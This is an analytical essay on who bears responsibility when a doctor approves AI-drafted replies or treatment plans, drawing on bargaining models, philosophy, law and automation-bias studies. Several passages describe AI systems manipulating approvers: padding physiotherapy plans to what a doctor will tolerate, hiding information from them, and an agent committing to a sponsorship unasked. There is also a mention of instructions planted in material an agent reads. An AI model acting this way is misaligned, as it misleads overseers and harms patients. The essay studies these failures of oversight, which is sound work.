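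For a doctor who reviews draft replies, the fallback is the work that refusal creates, which may mean writing a reply from scratch while two hundred other patients wait. Being able to edit the draft helps only as far as editing is easy. If the doctor could change 10 sessions to 5 with no effort, the system's choice of 10 would have no effect. If editing bothered the doctor as much as being 2 sessions off the ideal of 5, the doctor would let anything up to 7 through. The hospital largely determines how much trouble editing is, because it sets the pace of work and chooses the software.

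The proposer may also control what the approver knows. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models an approver who is unsure which outcome is best. In the main model, the approver's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal, and refusal leads to an outcome of 0. The approver therefore accepts any proposal up to twice their expected ideal.

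Suppose half of the hospital's patients need 1 session and half need 9, and the doctor can't tell from the screen which patient is which. The average need is 5, so the doctor accepts 10 for all of them. A doctor who could tell them apart would refuse 10 for the first group, because no sessions would be closer to what they need. Kim and colleagues prove that if both sides always want a change in the same direction, the proposer does best by revealing nothing. Revealing something can help the proposer when the approver might want no change or a change in the opposite direction, because it may win over an approver who would otherwise refuse everything.

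The proposer's advantage is smaller when the proposer doesn't know what the approver wants. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that such a proposer may do better with a menu than with a single offer. Under some conditions, the proposer's best menu contains everything between the fallback and the proposer's target, and the approver often gets exactly their ideal. The doctor would choose 5 from a list that runs up to 12. The offer of 10 therefore depends on the system predicting how high an offer the doctor will accept. A system with a record of the doctor's past approvals might be able to predict this, though that doesn't show that any hospital's system does.

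### Who chose the target?

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, admitted that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It also has a limited fit with AI, because it needs a proposer who has a target and adjusts the offer to what the approver will tolerate. The physiotherapy system has a target because the hospital gave it one, and the adjustment may happen without anyone planning it. If the company tests several versions of the system and keeps the one that produces the most approved sessions, it will tend to end up with a version that proposes 10.

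The model doesn't fit the harmful reply. Nobody meant to leave out the urgent advice, and the doctor would have added it if they had noticed it was missing. The physiotherapy plan is different because the doctor sees what is wrong with it and approves it anyway.

Advocates of co-agency are right that the system shaped the result in both cases. The objection to their description is that it assigns some of the responsibility to something that can't bear it. Medsker and Virmani recount how Air Canada tried to shift responsibility to a chatbot that had given Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812. If the argument had succeeded, Moffatt would have had a claim against a program that had no money to pay him.

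Someone who favours co-agency can answer that investigators should trace the system's contribution back to the people behind it. The patient has 5 sessions too many largely because the hospital chose a target of 12. This can be true even if the AI doesn't meet the conditions for joint action and isn't capable of deserving blame. *Behind the Paper* takes roughly this position. Its author wants accountability to "remain anchored" as systems take more initiative, and looks for responsibility in the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines.

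This is a good answer when somebody chose the target. It depends little on the word "co-agency", because Köhler, who regards AI as an instrument, would also trace the 12 back to the hospital.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody chose the goal a system ends up pursuing. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but it is hard to hold them responsible for behaviour they don't control. Society must then either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible for what it does. The paper applies this argument to AI agents, whose actions neither the developer nor the user can predict. An agent may depart from the user's instructions because of an error, for example, or because a third party has planted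 other instructions in the material it reads.

Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He ruled out the programmer, the commander and the machine as responsible parties, on much the same grounds as Human Rights Watch later did. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

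Requiring approval means a person consents to each action, but it may only hide the responsibility gap by attaching that person's name to the action. If the doctor couldn't have known about the omission, approving the reply doesn't change that. Elish makes a similar point when she describes operators as "liability sponges" who fill gaps in accountability. If the doctor isn't to blame, the proposer's share of the responsibility must fall on someone else or on nobody.

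*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigns much of the responsibility to the end user, who has "the final responsibility for using the entire chain of service in the first place". On this view, a user who agrees to the service is responsible for using it safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. That is plausible for somebody who chooses an agent for their own errands. But the doctor didn't choose the drafting system, so by the paper's own reasoning, the final responsibility for using it belongs to the hospital.

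Medsker and Virmani place the developers' responsibility "closest to the harm", because developers choose the training objectives and the initial permissions. They hold deployers responsible for the permissions and safeguards in actual use, and treat operators mainly as people who need protection from blame for things they couldn't prevent. This is fair to a doctor who has ten seconds per draft, but it would be too generous to one who had time to read the record and didn't.

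Others doubt that anyone bears the share at present. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports tests of AI agents and leaves open whether the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organisation should be responsible. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) argues that when agents are assembled from many parties' components, causation is spread over developers, platform operators and the people who maintain an agent's skills, in proportions nobody planned, so "no party clears the culpability threshold". *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers an agent with no identifiable owner, which might keep trading stocks from bank accounts it controls.

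The gap looks most real for the ownerless agent, but that agent has no approver either. In the hospital, everybody knows who built the system and who bought it, so the gap could at most be one in blameworthiness. If the company tested the system well, the hospital allowed enough time, and the doctor read carefully but missed something most doctors would have missed, nobody deserves much blame, and that may be the correct verdict. When a patient dies of a reaction that no competent surgeon could have foreseen, people don't usually look for someone to blame. They do expect an explanation, and somebody can owe the patient's family one without having been at fault.

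### Dividing responsibility or sharing it in full

The argument that no party meets the threshold for responsibility assumes that responsibility is a fixed quantity, divided among everyone who contributed until each share is too small to count. The fear that blaming the hospital excuses the doctor rests on the same assumption. Participants in the experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) may have shared it, since adding a developer to a story lowered their ratings of the human user.

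In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, and that nobody's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. Suppose two nurses are each supposed to check a patient for allergies before an injection, and neither bothers. Each would have been fully to blame if the other had never been hired. It would be strange if hiring a second careless nurse halved the first one's blame.

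Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI agents in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They write that responsibility "is not a pie", meaning that an agent's provider and its principal (the person who deploys it and sets its limits) can each be fully answerable for the same harm. They therefore expect an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, which leaves the practical problem of whom to ask first. They limit the claim to answerability and leave open who must pay compensation. The claim also covers only individual principals, so it would have to be extended to apply to an organisation such as a hospital.

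Both pictures are partly right, because they suit different kinds of responsibility. Compensation is a fixed quantity. If the patient's injury costs €90,000, every euro the company pays reduces what the hospital and the doctor owe. But one party's blame doesn't reduce another's. A hospital that learns of the company's poor testing has just as much reason to regret ignoring its own doctors' complaints.

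Parties who are all fully responsible can also differ in how much blame they deserve. A doctor who overlooked one missing line at the end of a long shift may deserve mild blame, while a hospital that ignored complaints for months deserves a lot. On Zimmerman's view, how much blame each party deserves depends on what that party did and knew, and isn't reduced merely because others are also to blame.

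Other people can still affect what someone should have done. If the doctor had good reason to believe that the company had tested whether the system left out urgent advice, the doctor had less reason to check for omissions. This excuse depends on what the doctor knew, so it holds even if the company is blameless. The hospital may similarly say that it relied on the doctor to catch omissions. Both excuses are weak if the parties never settled who was supposed to check.

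Shared responsibility could still be hard on the patient. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* takes up Helen Nissenbaum's worry that responsibility may become "so diffuse as to lose its bite". Even if three parties are each fully answerable, each can still refer the patient to the other two. Baum and colleagues consider this problem tractable because responsibility is shared rather than missing. They are probably right, but someone has to decide who answers first, or the patient will have to contact all three to find out.

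### The four dimensions of co-agency

*From Assistants to Agents*, the 2026 article on co-agency, offers a framework for sorting out such arrangements. Its author turns the four dimensions into questions in *From Fear to Framework*. The hospital might answer them like this:

| Dimension | Question | The hospital's draft replies |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Who sets the process in motion? | The patient writes, and the system drafts a reply before the doctor has seen the message. |
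| Decision scope | What kinds of decisions do people delegate, and how consequential are they? | The wording of the reply and, in effect, whether the patient learns that the symptom is urgent. |
| Oversight | Who can monitor, review, intervene or revise? | The doctor for each reply, and the hospital for the system as a whole. |
| Responsibility attribution | Who remains answerable when an outcome is harmful or contested? | The company, the hospital, the doctor, or several of them. |

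The row on decision scope is the most useful one here. The hospital may have thought it was delegating only the wording of emails, when it was also delegating part of the judgement about who needs urgent care. Someone who noticed this before the system went live might have kept messages about symptoms out of it. The paper also recognises that people at work can keep their formal authority while finding it harder to exercise.

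The framework is weaker for determining who is responsible. Its first three dimensions describe an arrangement, while the fourth is a judgment about it, and the author gives no rule for deriving that judgment from the description. Two hospitals could give identical answers for the first three dimensions and name different responsible parties in the fourth, and the framework wouldn't show which was wrong. The author does say that the framework isn't meant to settle policy questions in any sector, and that the examples are illustrations rather than findings.

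It also has no clear place for the proposer's target. The first three answers for the physiotherapy system would be the same whether the hospital had set it to aim for 5 sessions or 12. This is an odd omission from an account of how humans and AI jointly produce a result. *Behind the Paper* mentions institutional goals, so a hospital filling in the table could enter the target under initiative, but it would have no prompt to do so. Nyholm's older list is better here because it includes the question of whose preferences the machine follows.

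The author's remarks on healthcare are partly open to the objection to co-agency. The author calls for accountability to remain visible across clinicians, institutions, deployers and designers, but also across "AI-enabled clinical assistants or agentic systems". Read charitably, this means only that people should be able to see what the system did, but taken literally it includes the software among the parties that can be held to account, as Air Canada wanted for its chatbot. The author is more careful about government, calling for accountability "anchored in institutions rather than diffused across technical systems".

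A hospital could fix much of this by adding two rows to the table, one for who chose the system's goal and one for what happens if the doctor refuses. It should also keep the system's name out of the last row and allow that row to list more than one human or organisation.

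## What must be true for an approval to make the approver responsible?

People use "approve" for at least four different acts. Whether the doctor's name belongs in that last row depends partly on which of these the doctor performed by pressing "send".

A parent who signs the form for a school trip authorises it. She takes responsibility for letting her child go, but she doesn't vouch for the safety of the coach. An accountant who certifies a company's accounts endorses them as correct, so anyone who relied on them can ask the accountant to defend the figures. A shop owner who learns that an assistant has ordered fifty chairs without permission, and keeps them, ratifies the order and owes the money as if she had placed it herself. Someone who watches a neighbour's bonfire spread towards a fence and does nothing has only failed to stop it. They may be to blame, but only if stopping it was their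 job or they could easily have prevented serious damage.

| Act | What it looks like in the hospital | What the doctor has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising | The doctor lets the draft go out. | The decision to send it, given what the doctor could rely on others to have checked |
| Endorsing as correct | The doctor sends the draft as their own medical advice. | The content, including anything it leaves out |
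| Ratifying afterwards | The system has already sent the reply, and the doctor adopts it. | The decision to adopt it instead of correcting it |
| Failing to stop | The reply goes out after ten minutes without a veto. | The failure to act, if the doctor had a duty to watch |

The doctor's click could be an authorisation or an endorsement, and the button's label doesn't settle which. A patient who sees a doctor's name under the reply will take it as a doctor's advice, while the hospital's training material may describe the click as a quick check before release. If the doctor knows what patients will assume, it seems fair to hold the doctor responsible for the reply as their own advice, because patients rely on it and the doctor could have objected to the signature. If the hospital adds the signature without telling the doctor, the hospital, not the doctor, promised patients a doctor's advice.

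A doctor who only authorised the reply can argue that they relied on the company's testing. That defence is much weaker for a doctor who endorsed the reply, because good advice about an urgent symptom includes telling the patient to come in.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

An approver can mean the approval sincerely and still have had no real influence on the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to be effective at overseeing an AI system, which for them mainly means reducing its risks:

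- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

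On their account, someone with the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce the risk is morally responsible for doing so. To be effective, that person also needs fitting intentions. This seems right, because a doctor who could easily catch omissions but doesn't bother is useless as a safeguard but still responsible. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, though it acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions.

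A person who has only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options" lacks causal power. These options only seem to let the person influence the system, as when a stop button doesn't work or a workplace ignores the person's decisions by default. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on how responsible people feel when software limits their options, Faas, Uth and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices".

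An option can be real, rather than a pseudo-option, even if nobody would want to take it. Someone who can halt a whole production line for no reason, for example, has a real option. This distinction matters for employees because an employer can make refusing unpleasant without disabling the "refuse" button. Sterz and colleagues give the example of people who have to file a report whenever they override the system, and who may therefore not override a bad output.

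Their knowledge condition leaves out what a person should have known. They define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge. Taken literally, that definition could let a doctor escape responsibility by not reading the drafts. The condition works better if "access" means that the doctor could have learned enough with reasonable effort.

### One draft, four working conditions

A doctor is responsible for the missing advice if they have ten minutes to review the draft, can edit it, and see the patient's message and record next to it, unless only a specialist would have recognised the symptom. Ten minutes would not have been enough for the doctor to gain that knowledge.

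Now suppose the hospital allows six seconds per draft. A short time can be enough if the person can see the danger. Sterz and colleagues, for example, count it as self-controlled when someone sees that a factory robot is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. But at a typical reading speed of about four words a second, the doctor can read only about 24 words of the draft. That may be enough to notice the wrong patient's name at the top, but not to compare the reply with the message and work out what is missing. The doctor could therefore be responsible for a wrong name but not for the missing advice, even though the same click approved both. Sterz and colleagues' account allows this because it ties responsibility to particular risks.

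The hospital should be able to work out in advance whether a doctor has time to check the drafts. Reviewing 200 drafts takes 20 minutes at six seconds each, but more than 33 hours at ten minutes each. A hospital that gives one doctor 200 drafts a day has in effect decided that nobody will check them for omissions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

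A doctor with plenty of time may still be able only to approve or refuse a draft, not edit it. Suppose this doctor notices that the urgent advice is missing. If refused drafts go to a nurse who telephones the patient within the hour, refusing protects the patient, and a doctor who approves anyway is responsible for the harm. If refused drafts go into a queue that nobody opens until Monday, refusing stops the bad reply but leaves the patient without advice, so it is close to a pseudo-option for preventing this harm. The doctor may still be able to telephone the patient, though, in which case being unable to edit the draft is little excuse.

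With the physiotherapy plan, the lack of an edit button limits what the doctor is responsible for. By approving 10 sessions, the doctor becomes responsible for the patient getting 10 rather than none, but not for the patient getting 10 rather than 5, because the doctor had no way to bring about 5.

Finally, suppose the screen shows the draft but not the patient's message or record. Ten minutes spent reading a courteous and accurate draft won't reveal the symptom. Sterz and colleagues point out that understanding a system's input can be as crucial as understanding its output. But the doctor can see that the message isn't there. If it is two clicks away, the doctor should open it, and if the hospital has locked it, the doctor knows they are approving the draft without having read the message. If the screen instead cut off the last paragraph of the message without any sign, the doctor would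 also miss the symptom, but would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

### Approving without checking

Some approvers know that they aren't checking. The doctor with six seconds per draft, for example, might stop trying to read the drafts and just approve them.

This doctor may not be responsible for the omission, if no one could have caught it at that speed. But by approving the reply, the doctor knowingly lets the patient believe, falsely, that a doctor has considered it, and is responsible for that deception even if every draft is excellent. The patient might have telephoned the hospital if they had known. If each reply carried a notice that software wrote it and no doctor had read it, the doctor's click would only authorise sending it and would deceive nobody.

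A doctor who knows they aren't checking is in one way worse than one who wrongly thinks a glance is enough, because the first could have warned somebody. But the second may have been careless in forming that belief. If only the first deserved blame, approvers would have a reason to avoid thinking about how well they check.

People can also lose their power or knowledge through an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but she could have taken a taxi, and she knew what drink does to drivers. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for explaining her blame for the crash by going back to a choice that she controlled and whose risks she could foresee. A doctor who hid the patients' messages to get through the drafts faster can't excuse missing the symptom by saying it wasn't on the screen. A doctor who volunteered for 200 drafts a day for the extra pay is in a similar position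 if they could foresee how little they would read. If the hospital raised the number from 40 to 200 without asking the doctor, the manager made the relevant earlier choice.

Tracing works less well when attention fades slowly. A doctor may read every draft in January and almost none in June without ever deciding to stop, so there is no single earlier choice to trace responsibility back to, as there is when a drunk driver chose to drink. People are bad at noticing that their own attention has faded, even though they arguably have a new chance to notice every day. The hospital may have been better placed to see the change, if its system recorded how long each draft stayed open.

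Pressure from an employer rarely removes power, knowledge or self-control altogether. A doctor whose manager tells her to keep up or lose her job can still refuse a draft, but the pressure changes how much blame she deserves. In Baum and colleagues' distinction, a person who offers a justification denies that her conduct was at fault, while a person who offers an excuse admits the fault but denies that blame would be fair. A doctor who works fast because 200 patients would otherwise wait for weeks may have a justification. If she does it only to keep her job, she has at best an excuse.

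How far the pressure excuses her depends on what she stood to lose, what the patients stood to lose and whether she had a safer way to object. The threat of dismissal is a better excuse than the threat of a smaller bonus. Neither would excuse sending a draft she knew was dangerous, since adding a line about urgent care would have taken seconds. If she had reported the problem and her manager had told her to carry on, her excuse for missing the omission would be much stronger. The hospital can't use this excuse, because it applied the pressure.

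### Ratification and what the approver knew

Courts have long had to decide when approving another person's act makes it one's own. The law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, calls this ratification. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* quotes the institute's own summary of US law, which defines ratification as affirming an act that another person has already done, so that it has the same effect as if that person had been authorised to do it.

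Under the Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for US juries, ratification requires a conscious and affirmative decision to approve, made with full knowledge of all the relevant events. By this standard, a doctor whose screen cut off the symptom has not ratified the omission.

The doctor who knows they aren't checking has a weaker case. The American Law Institute reports a decision about five defendants and a company, AC Referral, that had broken a US law on telephone marketing. AC Referral was an agent for one of the five, but the court held that even this defendant wasn't bound, because it didn't know about the violation and had no information that would have alerted a reasonable person. A doctor who knows that the drafts are going out unread has such information. The court didn't address deliberate ignorance, but its reasoning suggests that an approver can't safely use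 it as a defense. Consent also has to specify what it covers, so one click that approves a whole day's drafts probably wouldn't count as ratification.

The comparison with ratification has several problems. Ratification concerns acts already done, but the doctor approves before the reply goes out. The comparison would better fit AI agents that act first and report later, like the one that agreed to the Davos sponsorship while its user slept. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons in which the agent consents to act for the principal. Software isn't a legal person and can't give that consent. In the AC Referral case, the court held that nobody can ratify the act of someone who neither was their agent nor claimed to be. Strictly applied, this would mean nobody can ratify what an AI did. A court could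 avoid this result by treating the software as a tool, but then the act would be the user's from the start, with nothing to ratify.

A more serious difference is that an AI system has no money to pay a claim. If the shop owner refuses the fifty chairs, the seller can often still make a claim against the assistant who ordered them, so the knowledge requirement protects the owner without leaving the seller uncompensated. If the doctor is not liable because of what the doctor didn't know, the patient needs a claim against the hospital or the company. Otherwise a hospital could reduce the number of people who are liable by showing its doctors less.

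### Cat's paw liability and what the proposer put in

In US employment law, "cat's paw" liability stops an organisation from clearing itself in roughly this way when a biased subordinate proposes something and an unbiased superior approves it. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey flatters a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire, then takes them.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist. The Court took his version of the disputed facts because a jury had found for him. His supervisor, Janice Mulally, resented his military duties and asked a colleague to help "get rid of him". She gave him a disciplinary warning for breaking a rule that he said didn't exist. The warning required him to report to her or her supervisor, Michael Korenchuk, whenever he had no patients. Korenchuk later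 accused him of leaving his desk without telling anyone, but Staub said he had left Korenchuk a voicemail.

Linda Buck, the head of human resources, relied on this accusation, read Staub's personnel file and fired him. Staub complained that Mulally had invented the original charge, but Buck didn't ask Mulally about it. Nobody claimed that Buck herself was hostile to reservists. The jury awarded Staub $57,640.

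An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had looked beyond what the two supervisors told her. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the act to get the employee fired, and the act is a direct enough cause of the firing. Buck's own judgement was also a cause, but injuries often have more than one. The Court pointed out that an employer could otherwise protect itself by having a personnel official, isolated from the supervisors, read the file before deciding. It sent the case back to the appeals court to consider whether a difference between the jury's instructions and the new rule required a new trial.

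The doctor's position resembles Buck's. If the same principle applied, the hospital couldn't clear itself just by having an honest person approve the result of a faulty process.

The judges disagreed about whether a careful investigation should change this. According to the law firm Troutman's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet*, Justice Alito argued that an independent investigation should clear the employer. The majority refused to adopt a fixed rule. In its opinion, quoted by the Ohio Employer Law Blog (2011), the employer is not liable if its investigation leads to the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased report. But the report may still count against the employer if the investigator considers it without establishing that the dismissal was entirely justified on other grounds.

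The majority's version sets a demanding standard for approvals, that the approver's reasons would hold up without the proposal. A doctor would meet it by reading the patient's message and deciding what the patient needs, but not just by reading the AI's draft and finding nothing wrong with it.

Cat's paw liability leaves out many cases involving AI because it requires the proposer to intend the result. The Court said it wouldn't be enough for Staub's dismissal to have been merely a foreseeable consequence of the supervisors' reports. In the physiotherapy case, the managers who chose a target of 12 sessions could supply the intention. But nobody intended the drafts to leave out urgent advice, so the injured patient would have to argue negligence, which *Staub* wasn't about.

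Under *Staub*, an employer might escape liability even for a biased decision, though other discrimination rules might still apply. Suppose a manager gives reservists unfairly low ratings for years, and a company trains a system on those ratings. The system then recommends firing a reservist whom the manager has never met, and an unbiased superior approves. The manager's hostility has led to a dismissal, as Mulally's did, but the manager never intended this one. The Court also declined to combine one employee's motive with another's act.

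The court in *Staub* said little about the responsibility of Buck, the approver, because Staub sued the hospital and not her. She probably bore some under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, because Staub's complaint gave her a reason to question Mulally and she had the power to do so.

### Tracking and tracing

The legal tests apply to a particular decision after it has gone wrong. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead set out general conditions for an automated system to be under "meaningful human control". As Baum and colleagues explain, the two conditions are called tracking and tracing.

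A system tracks a person's reasons if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. The hospital could test this with two messages that are identical except that one mentions an urgent symptom. If the system drafts the same advice for both, it isn't tracking the doctor's reason to see urgent patients quickly. The hospital could run the same test on the system and the doctor together. If the doctor would have approved the reply regardless of what it left out, the approval doesn't improve the tracking.

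A system can also track some reasons and miss others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons close to an action from more distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but still drive in a way that doesn't fit its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The drafting system might likewise follow every instruction about length and tone but produce drafts that don't reflect the doctor's commitment to patients' safety.

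The physiotherapy system tracks the hospital's wish for more income very well, so meaningful control must require more than that. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that systems must track the reasons people really have, whether or not those reasons move them. He acknowledges that if the patient's safety is a reason for everyone, a system that tracks it doesn't show who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that roles tie such reasons to particular people. Keeping this patient safe is the doctor's concern in a way that it isn't a passer-by's. Their answer is convincing for the doctor, but less so for an engineer at the company if nobody has spelled out what the engineer owes to patients.

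Tracing blame means going back to an earlier choice, but tracing in this theory means finding a suitable person. At least one person involved in designing or operating the system must understand what it can do and be in a position to bear moral responsibility for it. In the hospital, the engineer may know that the system tends to omit urgent advice but never see a patient's message, while the doctor sees the messages but doesn't know about the tendency. Together they know enough to prevent the harm, but neither clearly meets the condition alone. A warning from the company could fix this if the doctor had time to act on it.

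### Answering for harm without fault

Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, has a theory of why somebody may have to answer for a harm even when everyone did their job properly. He calls this strict moral answerability, after strict offences in criminal law, which don't require intention, recklessness or negligence.

On Kiener's analysis, certain people have the power to oblige the answerable person to respond. Baum and colleagues say that who has this power depends on whose interests the role was meant to protect, which here would include the patient's. The doctor might offer a justification or an excuse, deny that the reply caused the harm, or say that preventing this harm wasn't part of the role. If none of these is available, the doctor owes an acknowledgement or apology. The patient is still entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct why the system omitted the advice.

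David Shoemaker rejects the strict part. He thinks people are answerable only for harm that reflects their judgement, so that it would make sense for them to revise how they make decisions. They must also have had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did. A careful doctor who couldn't have foreseen the harm had no such opportunity, so on Shoemaker's view the doctor has nothing to answer for.

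Kiener agrees that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the relevant reasons, but he thinks an earlier opportunity is enough. People can respond to the same reasons by taking precautions against a type of harm before they face a particular instance of it. A doctor who insists on having patients' messages on the screen is responding to the danger of missed symptoms before this patient has written. So Shoemaker's objection shows only that the doctor lacked one kind of opportunity.

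This reply works best for people who control how the work is done. Baum and colleagues' example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles her correspondence under rules she sets in advance. If a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have predicted, she still has to answer for it, because she chose to use the secretary, decided what it was allowed to do and could review its work.

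The hospital's doctor made none of these choices. Kiener holds that anyone with a duty to guard against a harm has had an opportunity to take precautions. But an employer can assign someone a task without giving them the means to do it. If the doctor had a duty to catch every omission despite lacking the means, Kiener's claim would be false in this case. It seems more plausible that the hospital can't create such a duty just by writing "reviewer" in a contract. The hospital and the company would then answer for the omission, while the doctor would answer for what they could control, such as whether they reported the problem.

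Shoemaker could also challenge Kiener to say what counts as the same type of harm. Almost everyone in the hospital had some earlier chance to guard against "a patient suffers because of a bad reply", but nobody had a chance to guard against a type as narrow as "a patient describes this symptom in these words". The person's role may help to choose a sensible definition between these two. For a doctor, "an urgent symptom gets no urgent response" seems about right, since patients rely on doctors to recognise such symptoms.

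Baum and colleagues add that going through the motions of oversight doesn't fulfil the duty to oversee. If nobody can genuinely oversee a system, they say, the duty is to hold off using it. By the same reasoning, a doctor who knows the drafts are going out unread would have a duty to stop approving them. The hospital would then have to decide whether to send them without a doctor's name.

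## Do people catch an AI's errors when they review its proposals?

A doctor who has the time and information to check a draft may still miss its errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in a simulation similar to the hospital's case. They gave 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor addressed all four.

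Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only 5 of the 20 doctors flagged this error.

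At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. So for each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the text and left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as proof of careful review would wrongly count those drafts as carefully reviewed.

The numbers are small, so if 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true share among similar doctors could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so we can't tell how many of the misses the drafts caused. A doctor writing from scratch wouldn't have copied the outdated vaccination advice, but might well have overlooked the blood clot.

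This result partly excuses the hospital's doctor, although common behavior, such as speeding, can still be negligent. It also weakens the hospital's excuse that it relied on the doctor to catch omissions, if the hospital knows or should know that doctors often miss them.

### Errors of omission and commission

Research on this problem began in aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that fall under automation bias. People make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because an automated aid didn't detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

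A doctor makes an error of commission by leaving outdated vaccination advice in a reply, and an error of omission by not noticing that the draft ignores a possible blood clot. The draft about the child could lead to both, because it suggested a mild illness and didn't mention the dangerous one. Written drafts probably often blur the distinction. A pilot gets no message when a warning light fails to come on, but a draft with something missing still reads like a complete answer.

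*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on these errors. Eighty students operated a simple flight simulator, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew the aid could fail and their instruments were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives (65%), although their instruments showed the directives were wrong.

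The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An aid can therefore improve someone's average performance and also cause mistakes they would not have made alone.

Experienced pilots made errors of commission too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alert system gave a false engine-fire warning. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

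### Why reviewers miss errors

The simplest explanation is that people search for less evidence when a machine has already given them an answer, because the machine would save them little effort if they repeated all of its work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also notes that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can therefore overlook a missing warning more easily than a wrong dose, which they can check against the record.

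Trust learned from past accuracy gives people another reason not to check. Biro and colleagues suspected that the doctors in their study may have relaxed because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied an automated system's first failure after a run of correct performance. They linked incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, which means monitoring a system less closely than one should.

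Too much trust can't be the whole explanation, though. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong directives even though they thought it was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable. They seem to have relied on it because checking was a nuisance.

Doctors can also reasonably rely, to some extent, on an AI's good record. Suppose 1 draft in 100 is faulty, and a five-minute check always finds the fault. A doctor then spends an average of 500 minutes checking for each fault found. That time is well spent if the fault concerns a blood clot, but not if it is a misspelling. But the doctor has to decide how carefully to read before knowing which kind of fault the draft might contain.

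Anchoring can mislead even someone who looks at the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues describe it as people's tendency to agree more with an AI's decision when they see it before forming their own. A doctor who first reads a draft about a stomach virus may then take the child's vomiting as a symptom of the virus and overlook diabetic ketoacidosis, which also causes vomiting.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the earlier experiments and identified attention as the central factor. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine for a person's attention, and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices.

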